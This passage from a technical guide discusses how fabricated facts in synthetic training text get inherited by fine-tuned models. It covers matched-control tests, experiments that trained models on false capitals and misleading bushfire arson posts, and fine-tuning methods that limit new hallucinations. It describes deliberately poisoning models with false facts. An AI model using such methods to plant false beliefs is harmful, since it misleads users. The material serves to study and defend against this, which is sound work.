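The gain in accuracy came with a large loss of detail. Before fine-tuning, Mistral made about 63 claims per biography. After training with the internal filter, it made 10.5 and declined to answer 29% of the time. Multiplying the number of claims by the accuracy shows that supported claims per biography fell from about 19 to 8. Training on a random selection of claims also raised the scores, so some of the improvement comes from writing less.

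These results probably don't carry over to knowledge injection, because the experiment measured how accurately the models described other people, not whether they learned the facts in the training text. According to the researchers, the method works only if the model already knows about the entities in the test. Otherwise, the model may learn to decline to answer, which reduces false statements but teaches it no new facts. The researchers leave teaching new facts to future work.

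Llama 2 has no result because the internal filter classified every claim from the Wikipedia biographies as unsupported, which left nothing to train on. A filter of this kind could cause similar problems in knowledge injection, where the developer wants to keep unfamiliar facts. For example, it could reject the name of a company's new chief executive and accept the old one.

A developer could still try applying the internal filter only to additions, the claims that the triples don't support, and keep every claim that they do support. An addition that the model already rates as true is less likely to teach it something new. But the model might also rate a plausible invention such as "actor" as true, which would let it pass the filter, so this use would need testing.

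### Comparing two trained models

A developer can measure whether a model inherited fabricated facts by comparing it with a matched control, which is the same model trained on a cleaned version of the text.

1. List the fabricated facts. Collect the additions found by automatic checks and hand reading, look them up and keep the false ones. Record how many passages state each one.
2. Make a cleaned copy of the corpus by removing those statements. Keep the number and order of passages the same, and fill large gaps with neutral text.
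3. Train the same starting model on each version with the same settings. Train another model on the cleaned version with a different random seed, to see how much two clean models differ by chance.
4. Ask all the models about each fact in several wordings, and count how often they give the false answer.
5. Give them tasks that depend on the fact without stating it. For Maiava, one task could be to write a short biography, and another to sort a list of names into athletes and performers.

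Suppose the list has 400 fabricated facts. The model trained on the unfiltered text repeats 60 of them, and the control gives the same false answers for 20. The control wasn't trained on those statements, so its 20 matches are guesses or errors it had already learned. The unfiltered text therefore accounts for about 40 extra false answers, or 10% of the list. Without the control, the developer would have attributed all 60 to the unfiltered text.

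The result can also help decide how strict the filter should be. If the two models differ only on inventions that appear in ten or more passages, it makes sense to look for repeated inventions first. If they also differ on inventions that appear once, the project needs a stricter filter.

The test can't measure the effect of invented facts that nobody found, because they remain in both versions of the corpus. If the list comes only from an LLM judge, it may leave out most of the small additions. A smaller trial that uses fewer entities should keep all the passages about each one, or the invented facts will appear less often than in the full corpus. It should also mix in the same proportion of other text.

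Scoring should distinguish vague answers from false ones. *It's All Training* treats giving the right century as better than a precise but wrong date. It also measures how many of the stated facts are correct in open-ended descriptions of entities. These descriptions could reveal an invented occupation that the developer didn't think to ask about.

### Why direct questions are not enough

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used matched controls to compare models' answers with their behavior. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false fact. They trained the controls on the same text, but with the true capitals.

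The models then played a game that hadn't appeared in training. Each board had eight cities, including the true capital of a country and the false one. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was among four named cities. A program then picked the city that best fitted the answers, and could correct any single mistake. The program's rule never changed, so it could pick a different city only if the model's answers were different.

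The table shows four of the eight models. "Direct" is the percentage of direct tests in which the model gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one.

| Model | Direct, false training | False city chosen, control | False city chosen, false training | Right city chosen, control | Right city chosen, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
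| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |

Judging by direct questions alone, the false facts seemed to have almost completely replaced the true ones, but in the game they led to the false city much less often. Training on false facts lowered Gemma's rate of choosing the right city by 26 points, and only 10 of those points came from choosing the false capital. Other mistakes can occur when some answers are consistent with the true capital and others with the false one, leading the program to a third city.

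A correct direct answer didn't guarantee a correct decision either. After training on 500 false statements per fact, Qwen2.5-0.5B still favored the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which its choice changed from the true capital to the false one. In these cases, the model gave the false capital a far lower probability than the true one before the false training, and almost the same probability afterwards. Recording the probabilities as well as the answers would reveal this change.

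Tian and Rizoiu also trained Qwen3.5 on misleading Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced some form of legal action, and police had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The posts made up 1.76% of the training text.

When asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, the models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers. Models trained on corrected posts did so in 3, and models trained on neutral text in 1. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the original number, 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a search for 183 would have missed 8 of the 15 false accounts.

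The researchers then varied the number and the wording separately. When the training passages gave the correct number, 24, but described "arrests for arson", 58% of answers repeated the claim about arrests, compared with none when the passages gave the wrong number but described charges accurately. This matters for generators that keep every name and number but change the relation, such as the one that turned MC Hammer's Grammy nomination into a win. A test that checked only for the word "Grammy" would miss that error.

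Training on the correct facts afterwards didn't fully undo the damage. In one experiment, false capitals had replaced all the true ones in the training text. After correction, the models favored the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but they chose the right city on only 10.8% of boards. Random choice would give 12.5%, and control models that received the same correction scored 88.4%. When the original text had contained both true and false statements, the corrected models chose the right city 82.7% of the time.

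The correction experiments used a single model, and the game used far more false statements per fact than a generator would normally produce by accident. These results therefore don't show how often fabricated facts from triples would cause such problems, but they are a good reason to keep a copy of the model from before training. If the developer finds inherited errors during testing, they can clean the text and start again from that copy.

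### Errors that filtering cannot fix

A trained model can get facts wrong even if its training text was entirely true. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's tests, Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.4 points lower on a broad benchmark after training on false capitals. A control trained on true capitals lost only 0.3 points less, so most of the loss came from the extra training, not the false statements.

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it less accurate on facts it already knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy stayed stable.

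The damage depended on how closely the new names resembled old ones. The researchers made up place names from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and taught the model which country each was in. After learning that Bergadena was in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million made-up names, but by no more than 4 points at any scale when the researchers used random codes instead.

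Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's memory as a set of links between subjects and answers. Learning a new fact about subject j changes the score of answer y for an existing subject h by approximately

η⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, a is the new fact's answer, the u terms are the model's internal representations of answers, and ū is their average, weighted by the model's current predicted probabilities. The k terms represent the two subjects, and the angle brackets measure overlap. If the subjects overlap little, the last factor is close to zero and the old fact hardly changes. Bergadena and Milan overlap more, so teaching the model about one affects what it predicts about the other. Real people's names often share parts with other names, so adding many biographies could change old facts in the same way.

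Their remedy is self-distillation. They first train the model briefly on known facts and save a copy. For the rest of training, they penalise the model when its output probabilities move away from the copy's. This cut the drop on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new ones. Training only the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, also protected old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones, so this method is unsuitable for knowledge injection.

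Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the mix of new and known facts also matters. They trained models on four kinds of facts about fictional people: year of birth, year of death, university and field of study. When all the training examples of one kind were new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half, and it also did worse on the other kinds and on real Wikidata questions. A small set of only new facts did more harm than the same number of new facts mixed with known ones.

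Their remedy, KnownPatch, puts some known facts at the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, the model answered questions about known people almost as well as one trained only on known facts. Even 5% at the end worked much better than mixing the same facts in throughout. A developer can try this by ending training with verified facts the model already knew, then checking that it still remembers the new facts.

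A model can also fail to memorise a fact that its training text states correctly. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on triples from a Google knowledge graph, using up to 1.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Even the largest model, trained for the longest time on 1% of the graph, gave wrong answers for about 5% of the facts it had seen. Always choosing the most likely next word reduced this to about 1.5%, but the model then gave fewer of the correct answers when a question had several.

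Each triple appeared only once per pass through the data, and the models needed at least 20 passes to get close to their lowest error rates. Text with several wordings of each fact should make memorisation easier. Training for more passes also made the models worse on facts they hadn't seen.

Testing the model before training, along with the matched control, helps separate these causes.

| Likely cause | Before training | After cleaned text | After unfiltered text |
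|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated fact in the text | Doesn't give the false answer | Doesn't give the false answer | Gives the false answer from the text |
| Damage from learning new facts | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Correct fact not memorised | Doesn't know | Wrong or doesn't know | Wrong or doesn't know |

Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so the developer should look for these patterns across many facts and more than one training run. A stricter filter can help only with fabricated facts. If most errors appear whichever kind of text the model was trained on, stricter filtering would mainly reduce coverage, and it would be better to change the training method or add more wordings of the correct facts.
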